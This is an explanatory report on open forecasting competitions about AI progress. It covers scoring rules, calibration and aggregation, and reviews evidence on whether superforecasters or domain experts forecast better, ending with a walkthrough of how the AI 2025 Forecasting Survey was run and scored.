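# Open forecasting competitions on AI progress: do domain experts or generalist forecasters win?

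## What is an AI forecasting competition, and who counts as an expert or a generalist?

In an AI forecasting competition, entrants make numerical forecasts about artificial intelligence, and the organisers rank the entrants once the outcomes are known. Questions include how well the best system will do on a particular test, how much revenue the leading AI companies will report, and how many Americans will name technology as the country's most important problem. Some entrants are domain experts, who build or study AI for a living. Others are generalists, who forecast elections, wars and prices as well as AI, and who claim skill at forecasting itself. Which group does better depends partly on how "better" and "expert" are defined.

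AI Digest, a publisher of explainers on AI, and the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, ran a survey that included the question "What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?" FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. When the survey opened, the best systems solved 2% of the problems. About three weeks later, OpenAI announced a model, o3, that scored roughly 24%, already above the median forecast people had made for the end of 2025.

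A forecast of this kind starts with the forecaster's median, the score they think the best system is as likely to beat as to miss. Entrants could add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. A full entry might be 40%, with an interval from 25% to 65%. The median entrant's forecast was 40%. The resolution, which is the organisers' ruling on the correct answer, was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath.

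Other organisers collect forecasts in different formats, and some ask for percentiles. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for December 2026 at $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. Her 80th percentile is nearly four times as far from the median as her 20th, which the median alone would not show. Traders in a market on the FrontierMath question, also titled *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, instead spread their probability over ranges of scores. In one snapshot they gave 57% to a score below 35% and 9% to the range from 40% to 45%, where the answer fell. For a yes-or-no question, a single probability is enough.

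### Three formats

The AI Digest survey was a contest that anyone could enter. Everyone saw the same questions, and entries closed on a fixed date. This makes the ranking easy to interpret, although people who entered after the o3 announcement had information that earlier entrants lacked. All questions were optional, so two people on the same leaderboard may have answered different questions.

Public forecasting platforms run all year. Members choose questions, revise their forecasts as news comes in, and are ranked on a leaderboard that updates as questions resolve. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* puts the membership of one such platform, Good Judgment Open, at more than 100,000. Another large platform, Metaculus, also carried the FrontierMath question. Its page, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, shows 22 forecasters and a latest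 estimate of 42.4%. A platform's estimate can change until shortly before the answer is known, so the dates matter when comparing it with a survey median from the previous January. On some platforms, people trade contracts instead of stating probabilities. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for $0.60, the price implies a 60% chance.

The organisers of an invited panel choose its forecasters, usually to represent specified types of people. The largest such panel on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts, 60 forecasters with outstanding records and about 1,400 members of the public over its first three rounds. Panels give the cleanest comparison between groups because the groups answer the same questions at about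 the same time. But panels are small, and their membership depends on whom the organisers consider an expert and who accepts the invitation.

"AI forecasting" can also mean forecasting by AI systems on any subject, and competitions between such systems are different from competitions to forecast AI progress. Metaculus (2026) runs tournaments in which developers enter automated forecasters for $175,000 a year in prizes. The distinction between contests for AI systems and contests for people is becoming less clear, because AI systems now enter both. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a general contest, for the first time, with humans in third and fourth place. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms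 involved, compares such placings to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests.

### Scoring a yes/no forecast

A contest needs a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a score. Write p for the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and o for the outcome, with 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two rules dominate:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Log score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

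A perfect forecast scores 0 on both the Brier and log scores. Worse forecasts have higher Brier scores and lower log scores, which are negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. Some tournaments add the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every Brier score on a yes/no question but doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose two people forecast an event, one at 10% and one at 25%, and it happens. The Brier scores are (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. The log scores are ln(0.10) = −2.30 and ln(0.25) = −1.39. Both rules favour the person who said 25%. The rules part ways when the forecasts grow more extreme:

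| Probability given to an event that happens | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5625 | −1.39 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

If an event happens, lowering its forecast from 25% to 10% worsens a forecaster's Brier score by about 0.25. Lowering it from 10% to 1% adds only 0.17 more, because the worst possible Brier score is 1 and the forecaster is already close to it. Under the log rule, the same two steps worsen the score by 0.92 and then 2.30. The log score depends on the ratio between probabilities, so every further division by ten worsens it by another 2.30, and a forecaster who gave the event zero probability scores minus infinity. Organisers who use the log rule often cap the probabilities for this reason. One confident miss can ruin an entrant's overall score under the log rule, while the Brier rule gives nearly the same score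 to forecasts of 1% and 0.1%.

If the event had not happened, the person who forecast 10% would have won, with a Brier score of 0.01 to the other's 0.0625. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of who was the better judge.

Both formulas are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the chance is q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Without this property, a contest would reward people for reporting probabilities they don't believe. LEAP bases its accuracy prizes on proper scoring rules, and Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work in which forecasters paid this way were more accurate than those without such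 an incentive.

### Calibration, and the difference between a person and a crowd

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. If 30% of a contest's questions resolve "yes", someone who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier and log scores reward both calibration and the ability to make this distinction.

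To measure calibration on numerical questions, Epoch AI checked how often entrants' 80% intervals in the AI Digest survey contained the result. On FrontierMath, 76.5% of 132 valid intervals did, and on company revenue, 57.7% of 111 did. Across all seven numerical questions, the figure was about 77% of 906 intervals, close to the 80% that entrants claimed. The 906 intervals are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only seven outcomes. When revenue came in at nearly twice the median forecast, 47 intervals missed at once. The pooled figure also can't show that any one entrant was well calibrated, since each supplied at most seven intervals. People learn calibration from frequent feedback, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions about the COVID-19 pandemic, gives weather forecasters as the standard example. Entrants in a yearly AI contest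 get feedback from it only once a year.

The 40% forecast for FrontierMath was an aggregate forecast, a single number that the organisers made by combining many people's forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the method, which is to take the median of the forecasters' medians. Aggregates tend to beat most of the people in them because some forecasts are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. If three people say 20%, 40% and 75% and the answer is 40.7%, their median is off by less than one point, while their individual forecasts are off by an average of almost 19 points.

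Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was well below the result among people who entered before the o3 announcement, and around 10% too high among those who entered afterwards. The pooled forecast was almost exactly right because the two groups' errors cancelled out, so its accuracy doesn't show that the typical entrant knew how fast the scores would rise.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

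"Superforecaster" is a label for people selected for their forecasting accuracy. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five university teams competed on hundreds of political, economic and military questions, most of which resolved within a year. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* gives the example of whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. One team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's superforecasters as the most accurate 2% of forecasters in each tournament year.

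Murphy and colleagues define a superforecaster as someone who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of ACE or was a highly accurate performer on Good Judgment Open, from which the company Good Judgment Inc. adds people to its pool. Most qualified through ACE. Selection from Good Judgment Open is less mechanical, since the company weighs "accuracy, quality, and other factors". Neither route requires any record of forecasting AI. The label means that a person once did exceptionally well on questions that were mostly geopolitical and mostly short-term. Plenty of excellent forecasters have never held it, including many who became known through Metaculus.

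This report defines a domain expert as someone with professional or academic experience in the question's field, but there is no standard rule, and criteria vary by study. LEAP's organisers recruited computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and people who work on AI policy. They looked for highly cited authors, contributors to leading models and research staff at think tanks. The policy group was the largest, with 119 of the 339 experts.

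A pilot study by METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute used a much looser standard. It compared ten superforecasters with eight "AI forecasting domain experts", whom the organisers invited for technical research experience in machine learning or for experience in forecasting AI progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a relevant master's degree, and three more had done machine-learning research. The other three qualified through forecasting AI. METR warns that the eight do not represent AI experts in general.

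The AI Digest survey asked entrants how many years of professional or academic experience they had in AI, but it had no separate category for experts. Of the entrants, 73% reported some experience, and 80% of those reported five years or less, so only about one entrant in seven reported more than five years.

"Expert" can therefore mean a researcher who trains models at a laboratory, an analyst who writes about export controls, someone who works on preventing harm from AI, or a professional forecaster of AI timelines. Their knowledge differs. The laboratory researcher may have a good idea of which benchmark AI will beat next but no better idea than anyone else of how Americans will answer a poll, though both questions appeared in the same survey. Professional AI forecasters are hard to classify because they know the field and have also practised forecasting. Cotra, whom Epoch AI describes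 as an AI forecasting researcher, is one such entrant. If a study counts people like her as experts, its comparison of experts with generalist forecasters is partly a comparison between two groups of forecasters.

### Three ways to compare the groups

Even when it is clear who counts as an expert or a generalist, "experts beat generalists" can refer to the average individual in each group, the group's aggregate forecast, or its best individual. These comparisons can give different results. Suppose the answer to a question is 40, three experts forecast 10, 40 and 70, and three generalists all forecast 30. The average expert misses by 20 and the average generalist by 10, so the generalists win on that measure. But the experts' median forecast and their best individual forecast are both exactly right, while the generalists' are both off by 10.

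Comparing the best expert with the best generalist is also flawed because it favours the larger group. If LEAP's 339 experts and 60 superforecasters were all equally skilled, and luck alone decided who came top, the winner would still be an expert about 85% of the time. An open contest with far more AI professionals than generalists will tend to have AI professionals at the top of its leaderboard, regardless of which group is more skilled.

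Comparing one group's aggregate with the other group's individuals is even worse. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the tournament's short-term questions, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations. Comparing a superforecaster aggregate with a typical expert, or an expert aggregate with a typical superforecaster, would therefore have shown a large difference that came almost entirely from aggregation.

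## Do generalist forecasters beat specialists in other fields?

Research on political forecasting led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock gives good evidence that some people forecast consistently better than others. It gives much less evidence about how those people compare with specialists, because few studies have put the same questions to both groups and combined their answers in the same way. Many people still come to AI forecasting contests believing that skilled generalists beat specialists, largely because of this research and a widely repeated claim that amateurs outdid American intelligence analysts by 30%.

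### Tetlock's experts and "dilettantes"

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They typically gave probabilities for three possible futures, in which some quantity rose, fell or stayed about the same. The experts did little better than someone who knew nothing about the subject and gave each future a probability of one third. In Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, researchers from Tetlock's later project recall that people often struggled, even in their own field, to beat simple actuarial models, which forecast from past frequencies.

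Tetlock's book is also known for finding that specialists did no better than "dilettantes". Gavin Leech went back to the book and reports in a comment that the dilettantes were also experts with doctorates, answering questions outside their own area. Tetlock doesn't define the term until the last appendix. The undergraduates in the study, who were amateurs in the ordinary sense, did far worse than the experts. Leech's comment is under *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review for which he and Misha Yagudin, of the research consultancy Arb, looked for every study that compares forecasters with experts.

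So the book is evidence that deep knowledge of one region adds little to forecasting accuracy beyond what broader expert training provides. It could not show whether talented amateur forecasters beat specialists, because nobody had yet identified such a group.

### The Good Judgment Project and lasting skill

The Good Judgment Project, which won the ACE tournament, moved each year's new top forecasters, called superforecasters, into teams of their own for the following year. If they had reached the top by luck, their accuracy would have slipped back towards the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Barbara Mellers and other researchers on the project reported in 2015 that the superforecasters instead became more accurate.

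The move to elite teams complicates this result, because superforecasters could then share information with other strong forecasters. In *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), some of the project's elite forecasters traded individually in a prediction market. Their market still beat one with about three times as many ordinary forecasters, so individual skill must explain at least part of the advantage. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu found, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, and that people who did well on intelligence tests before a tournament forecast better in it.

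The Good Judgment Project beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. These margins are over other forecasting teams, so they don't show how the project would have done against specialists.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

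People who argue that generalists beat specialists usually cite a comparison with American intelligence analysts. On 1 November 2013 David Ignatius of the *Washington Post* wrote that the Good Judgment Project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepts and other secret material. Later writers often support the figure with a study by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues. The finished study cannot have been Ignatius's source. It used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and fewer than 20% of them had closed when his column appeared, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*.

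Goldstein and colleagues compared analysts, who had access to classified information and traded on an internal prediction market, with amateurs in the Good Judgment Project. For the amateurs, the researchers used the project's most accurate method of combining forecasts, "all surveys logit". The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23 and the amateurs' combined forecast had 0.15, an error about 35% lower.

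All surveys logit combined the most recent forecasts from a selection of people, giving more weight to those with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological profiles. It then "extremized" the result, which means pushing it towards 0% or 100% to correct for the excess caution that averaging tends to produce. One way to do this is to square the odds, so that an average of 80% (4 to 1) becomes about 94% (16 to 1). The analysts' market price was not adjusted in these ways.

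The project also ran an ordinary prediction market, which allows a fairer test. Leech and Yagudin report that this market did about as well as the analysts' market. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a later review for the think tank Institute for Progress, they put the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. The simple average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Most of the famous gap therefore seems to come from the way the project combined its forecasts.

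A contest on disease outbreaks shows how much the method of combining forecasts can matter. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, used an algorithm that also grew out of IARPA research, with similar weighting and extremizing. On 54 questions, the plain average of everyone's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.331, while the algorithm scored 0.245 with the same pool of people, a 26% improvement.

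Goldstein's team also chose the "all surveys logit" method after seeing how the project's methods had performed. Choosing the winner afterwards overstates its advantage, since some of its lead will be luck. They reply that several other methods came within 2% of it, so this problem is probably small.

More importantly, the study did not isolate superforecasters. All surveys logit drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin described the result as a win for superforecasters but corrected this after a reader objected. Good Judgment then confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, concede that the company's website had added to the confusion.

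They offer an indirect argument instead. The following year, the project ran a market for superforecasters alone, and the project's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between that market and all surveys logit. Since all surveys logit had beaten the analysts by 34.7% the year before, superforecasters would presumably have beaten them too. But the argument combines results from different years, and failing to detect a difference between two methods doesn't establish that they are equally accurate. In 2024, Atanasov and colleagues, who include Mellers and Tetlock, still cited Goldstein's work for the stronger claim that elite forecasters in teams were more accurate than analysts with classified information.

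The analysts were also imperfect stand-ins for specialists. They chose which questions to trade on, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble, as Christian Ruhl notes in a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review. He adds that a classified market has to restrict who can take part, and that markets with few traders tend to work badly.

It is unclear whether the market was more accurate than the analysts' ordinary written reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018) found that it was, but they scored the reports by having five outside analysts read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, replied that readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also produced more accurate estimates from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. The reports' scores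 may therefore have reflected the readers' forecasting skill as much as the accuracy of the reports.

### What the reviews conclude

Leech and Yagudin split "forecasters are better" into separate claims and gave their confidence in several. They were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public, which they called almost trivial because forecasters care more about current affairs and put in more effort. They were 95% confident that such forecasters beat simple statistical models, and 85% confident in their account of the intelligence study. They also suggested, with 33% confidence, that becoming a top forecaster may not be very hard, and that expertise plus basic training and regular practice could be enough.

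They found surprisingly few studies of whether forecasters beat experts, and many were poorly reported. Only one, an unpublished extension of the disease contest run by Sell and colleagues, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters did about 3% better.

In the published part of that contest, 562 volunteers made forecasts over 15 months on 61 questions about 19 diseases. Public-health professionals made up 54% of the volunteers, and another 15% worked in other health fields. Hypermind, the company that ran the platform, also invited skilled traders from its prediction market, and 132 of them took part. Seven of the final top ten were health professionals, almost exactly their share of the entrants. Five of the ten were Hypermind traders, who made up only 23% of the entrants. If all entrants had been equally likely to reach the top ten, the chance of five or more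 traders doing so would have been about 6%. This hints that a forecasting record mattered more than a health background, although the traders may also have been more active. The winner was both a public-health professional and a Hypermind trader.

The Institute for Progress review reports the same pattern in the unpublished data, where experts with forecasting experience did best. It adds that the 3% may understate the forecasters' advantage, because every expert in the contest had chosen to take up forecasting, and a typical epidemiologist might have done worse.

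Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, replied to Leech and Yagudin that most of the research they cite doesn't include superforecasters. He thinks combining superforecasters with experts works best, and that asking which group wins is the wrong question. Hatch has a commercial interest in superforecasting, but he is right about the cited research. His point also weakens the case for superforecasters, since a study without them can't show that they beat experts.

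By 2023 Leech and Yagudin had come to view forecasters somewhat more favourably. They suspected that the best forecasters had an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no training in probabilities, but stressed that hardly any research compares top forecasters with top experts. They also gave a practical reason to consult forecasters. A forecaster's record is public and easy to check, whereas it is hard to tell which of a hundred professors predicts well. So someone seeking advice may be choosing between one of the best forecasters and an average expert, even in a field where the best expert would beat both.

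### Direct comparisons during the pandemic

Several studies directly compared expert and non-expert forecasts about COVID-19, and their results depend heavily on who the non-experts were. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter put four questions to 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. The researchers separately analysed laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

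| Question, as of the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Numerate laypeople's median | All laypeople's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

The experts came closer than the laypeople on all four questions, though the outcomes for infections and death rates are estimates from a model. The gap was small for deaths and much larger for infections, which the typical layperson underestimated by a factor of about 25. Both experts and laypeople were overconfident. Each person gave a 75% interval for every question, so about three of the four should have contained the answer. On average, 1.8 of the experts' intervals did, compared with 0.7 for the numerate laypeople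 and 0.5 for the full lay sample.

This is good evidence that experts beat the general public, and that being good with numbers doesn't close the gap. It has little bearing on generalist forecasters, because the laypeople had no record of forecasting. Recchia and colleagues say they would not expect untrained experts to beat large groups of practised forecasters.

From early 2020, researchers surveyed American experts in infectious-disease modelling every week, and practised forecasters from Metaculus joined from the tenth survey. Metaculus later published a comparison in which its crowd did better than the experts. On four questions where people spread their probability over ranges, the experts' average Brier score was 0.66 and the crowd's was 0.30 (lower is better). On four more that asked for a number, the experts' median was off by about 26% on average and the crowd's by 11%.

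Eight questions are very few, and the details make the result look weaker. The experts were closer on two of the four numerical questions. Much of the crowd's lead came from a single question on new cases in Georgia, where the experts missed by 58% and the crowd by 6.5%. Without that question, the average errors are about 15% for the experts and 13% for the crowd. Metaculus was also scoring its own forecasters, and its page gives two different expert scores for the same question. Its tally of the Brier scores leaves out a question with an ambiguous resolution, on which the experts had done better. In a second table that includes this question, the gap narrows to 0.73 for the experts against 0.51 for the crowd.

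The experts did better on a longer-range forecast. Recchia and colleagues report that in early May 2020 the surveyed experts' median forecast for US COVID-19 deaths by the end of the year was 256,000, and the Metaculus median was 197,000. The official count was 379,705. The experts were too low by a third and Metaculus by almost half, although both groups' 80% intervals contained the answer. This is only one question, but it gives reason to doubt that the crowd understood the epidemic better overall.

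The experts also seem to have improved at the weekly questions. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022), who ran the surveys, compared the experts with a hypothetical "unskilled forecaster". When predicting new cases for the coming week, the median expert did worse than this benchmark in each of the first five surveys, then beat it in seven of the last eight. Regular feedback is a plausible explanation, but the researchers also changed how they asked for probabilities during the series, and the epidemic may have become easier to forecast after the first weeks of rapid growth.

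In the summer of 2021, a British contest asked people to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse et al.) compared the median forecast of self-described experts with that of everyone else. Two weeks ahead, experts did slightly better on cases. On deaths, experts did better when the score counted errors in absolute numbers, but non-experts did better when it counted them in proportion to the outcome. The median of both groups together beat each group on its own two weeks ahead, which fits Hatch's advice to combine them. Only 21 of the 90 entrants were experts and most people forecast only once, so the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

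### Predicting the results of an experiment

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran a much larger comparison with unusually clear outcomes (*Predicting Experimental Results*, 2016). Nearly 10,000 online workers did a simple task under 18 conditions, some of which offered money and others psychological encouragement, such as comparison with other workers. DellaVigna and Pope told forecasters the results of three conditions and asked them to predict the average effort in the other 15. The forecasters were 208 academic experts, 147 doctoral students in economics, 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 online workers.

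The academics made smaller errors than every group except the doctoral students, who were at least as accurate. The undergraduates did somewhat worse than the academics, the business students clearly worse, and the online workers much worse. Among the academics, more expertise didn't improve accuracy. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and having published on the topic of a condition made no difference.

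The academics' advantage disappeared when DellaVigna and Pope scored people on how well they ranked the conditions. Individuals in all these groups did about equally well, with an average correlation of roughly 0.4 between their ranking and the true one. The online workers' average forecast had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the academics'. Many non-experts had misjudged the general level of effort. Someone who guesses every condition 300 points too high makes large errors but can still rank them perfectly. Forecasters in AI contests mostly predict levels, such as a benchmark score or a revenue figure, and expertise helped people predict levels in this study.

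DellaVigna and Pope also looked for "superforecasters", a term they used more loosely than Good Judgment does. They used people's effort, confidence and accuracy on some conditions to predict who would do well on others. The top 20% of undergraduates and doctoral students chosen this way beat the academics by 15%. A short record of accuracy was a better guide than a title or a list of publications. This result compares a selected group with all the academics, so it doesn't show that the best non-experts beat the best experts. Selecting academics the same way improved accuracy less.

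### When should each group do better?

Generalists should be strongest when there is a clear base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Tetlock's experts struggled to beat models built on base rates, which anyone can look up and use. Short-term questions help too, because forecasters soon find out how wrong they were and can adjust. Most of the ACE tournament's questions were short-term. Specialists can also learn from feedback, but few have their predictions scored regularly. Some also have professional reasons to withhold their real opinions. Leech and Yagudin give the example of staff at a science-funding agency, who may feel pressure to be optimistic about the projects they have backed.

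Specialists should do better when a question requires technical knowledge to understand or to get the scale of the answer roughly right. Leech and Yagudin note that most outsiders would not understand what they were forecasting in research mathematics. The infections question in Recchia and colleagues' survey was a milder case. The true number of infections was far above the official case count, and people who worked with disease data were more likely to know how large the difference might be.

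Private information can help insiders even on questions that anyone can understand. American intelligence agencies called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021 and later called it very high. Metaculus users did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022, days before the invasion.

Leech and Yagudin suggested in 2022 that machine learning might be a field where expertise helps forecasters, an idea the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested later that year. They reasoned that predicting how AI systems will improve with more data and computing power requires understanding how those systems work. They were 40% confident in this suggestion, and they proposed combining expertise with forecasting skill by recruiting capable machine-learning researchers who are keen on forecasting, then selecting the good forecasters among them by their results.

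## How is an open contest on AI progress run?

The organisers of a forecasting contest choose the questions and the scoring rule and, once the year is over, decide the answers. Each decision affects who comes top. The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, run by AI Digest (also known as Sage) and the AI Futures Project, is a good contest to follow from start to finish because its organisers publicly explained many of their decisions.

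### Questions, entrants and background figures

The organisers advertised the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and among people they knew. Binksmith and colleagues point out that others may have heard of it from well-known AI researchers who published their own forecasts, including Cotra, Peter Wildeford and Ryan Greenblatt. Entrants didn't need a qualification or a forecasting record. They stated their experience in AI, and could also say when they expected AI to outperform people at every cognitive task and how likely they thought it was that such AI would be extremely bad for humanity. The organisers wanted these answers so they could later compare experts with non-experts, and people who expected fast progress with people who didn't.

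Five of the eleven forecasting questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks. The starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, though higher scores are possible. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests everyday computer use, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. The fifth benchmark was FrontierMath.

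Four questions were about the ratings OpenAI gave its own models for dangerous capabilities, on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. Entrants gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025. One of the remaining two questions was about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). The other was about the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's monthly poll.

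Epoch AI lists the starting figure and the final ruling for each question:

| Question | Figure at the time of the survey | Final ruling |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40.7% |
| OpenAI rating for cybersecurity: Medium or higher? | Low | Yes |
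| OpenAI rating for model autonomy: Medium or higher? | Low | Yes |
| OpenAI rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats: High or higher? | Medium | Yes |
| OpenAI rating for persuasion: High or higher? | Medium | None |
| Combined annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 0.625% |

Entrants also saw how well people did on most of the benchmarks. For RE-Bench, the survey page said that the median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours and an expert at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. It also gave an estimate of the highest possible score on each task. Epoch AI averaged these estimates and got 1.82, but some entrants forecast a higher score. Epoch AI suspects from their written reasons that these entrants hadn't considered the limit.

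The starting figures matter because many people forecast by multiplying or extending them, and some of these figures were wrong. Entrants read that the best Cybench score was 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model without the organisers knowing. The organisers updated the reference numbers, including the SWE-bench figure, several weeks after the survey opened. Epoch AI found that some people who forecast slow progress on SWE-bench had reasoned from the older figure of 55%.

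The revenue baseline of $4.7 billion was the most misleading. It combined $3.6 billion for OpenAI as of August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic at the end of the year, and $100 million for xAI. Epoch AI later put OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the $4.7 billion baseline. The same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline may explain roughly 40% of the median forecaster's error. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that she relied on the outdated baseline. She had also misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, but concluded that this hadn't mattered because she had multiplied the baseline by a growth rate.

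The entry window also made forecasters harder to compare. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 forecast before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 afterwards. The AI Futures Project reported its staff's ranks both overall and among people who entered in the same period. The same-period ranking is fairer, although two people who both entered before o3 could still have forecast weeks apart.

### From a forecast to a score

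A yes-or-no forecast is simple to score because the entrant states the probability of the outcome. A numerical forecast such as "40%, with an 80% interval from 25% to 55%" does not give a probability for a result of 40.7%, so the organisers must first turn it into a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely the entrant thinks each possible result is. The curve's height at the actual result is the probability density. On a percentage scale, this is roughly the probability the entrant gave to a range one percentage point wide around the result. The entrant's log score is the logarithm of this density.

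Epoch AI reports that leaderboard scores ranged from about −6 to 2, but neither its analysis nor the organisers' posts include the scoring formula. The example below illustrates the general method with a normal distribution (a bell curve).

A normal distribution has a centre, m, and a spread, σ, called the standard deviation. Its central 80% extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre. An interval from 25% to 55% is 30 points wide, so σ is 30 divided by 2.56, or 11.7 points. If the result is x, the log score is:

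log score = −ln(σ√(2π)) − (x − m)² / (2σ²)

The first term gets worse as the interval widens. The second gets worse as the forecast moves away from the result, and it does so much faster when the interval is narrow. With a result of 40.7%, four imaginary entrants would score as follows:

| Median | 80% interval | Density at 40.7% (per point) | Log score | Log score minus the other three's average |
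|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% to 45% | 0.101 | −2.30 | +5.2 |
| 40% | 25% to 55% | 0.034 | −3.38 | +3.8 |
| 60% | 45% to 75% | 0.0088 | −4.74 | +2.0 |
| 60% | 55% to 65% | 0.0000005 | −14.52 | −11.0 |

Narrowing the interval from 30 points to 10 improves the log score by about 1.1 for someone whose median is 40%, but worsens it by almost 10 for someone whose median is 60%. People should therefore give a narrow interval only if they are that confident.

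The last column subtracts the other entrants' average score from each entrant's score. This lets an organiser add up scores for questions with different units, such as revenue and mathematics. Measuring revenue in millions of dollars instead of billions would make every density a thousand times smaller and lower every log score by 6.9, but the subtraction cancels that change. It also helps people who answer only the hardest questions, because their rivals on those questions tend to score badly too. But a score then depends on who else enters. The person who said 60% with a wide interval was 19 points out and still gets a positive score because one rival did very badly. A single rival matters much less in a contest with hundreds of entrants.

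The leaderboard appears to have used a similar formula. Epoch AI split entrants by when they expected human-level AI, and the two groups' average scores on the benchmark questions were −0.014 and 0.059. These averages are near zero, and the worst score is much further from zero than the best. A relative log score would tend to produce this pattern, but other formulas could too.

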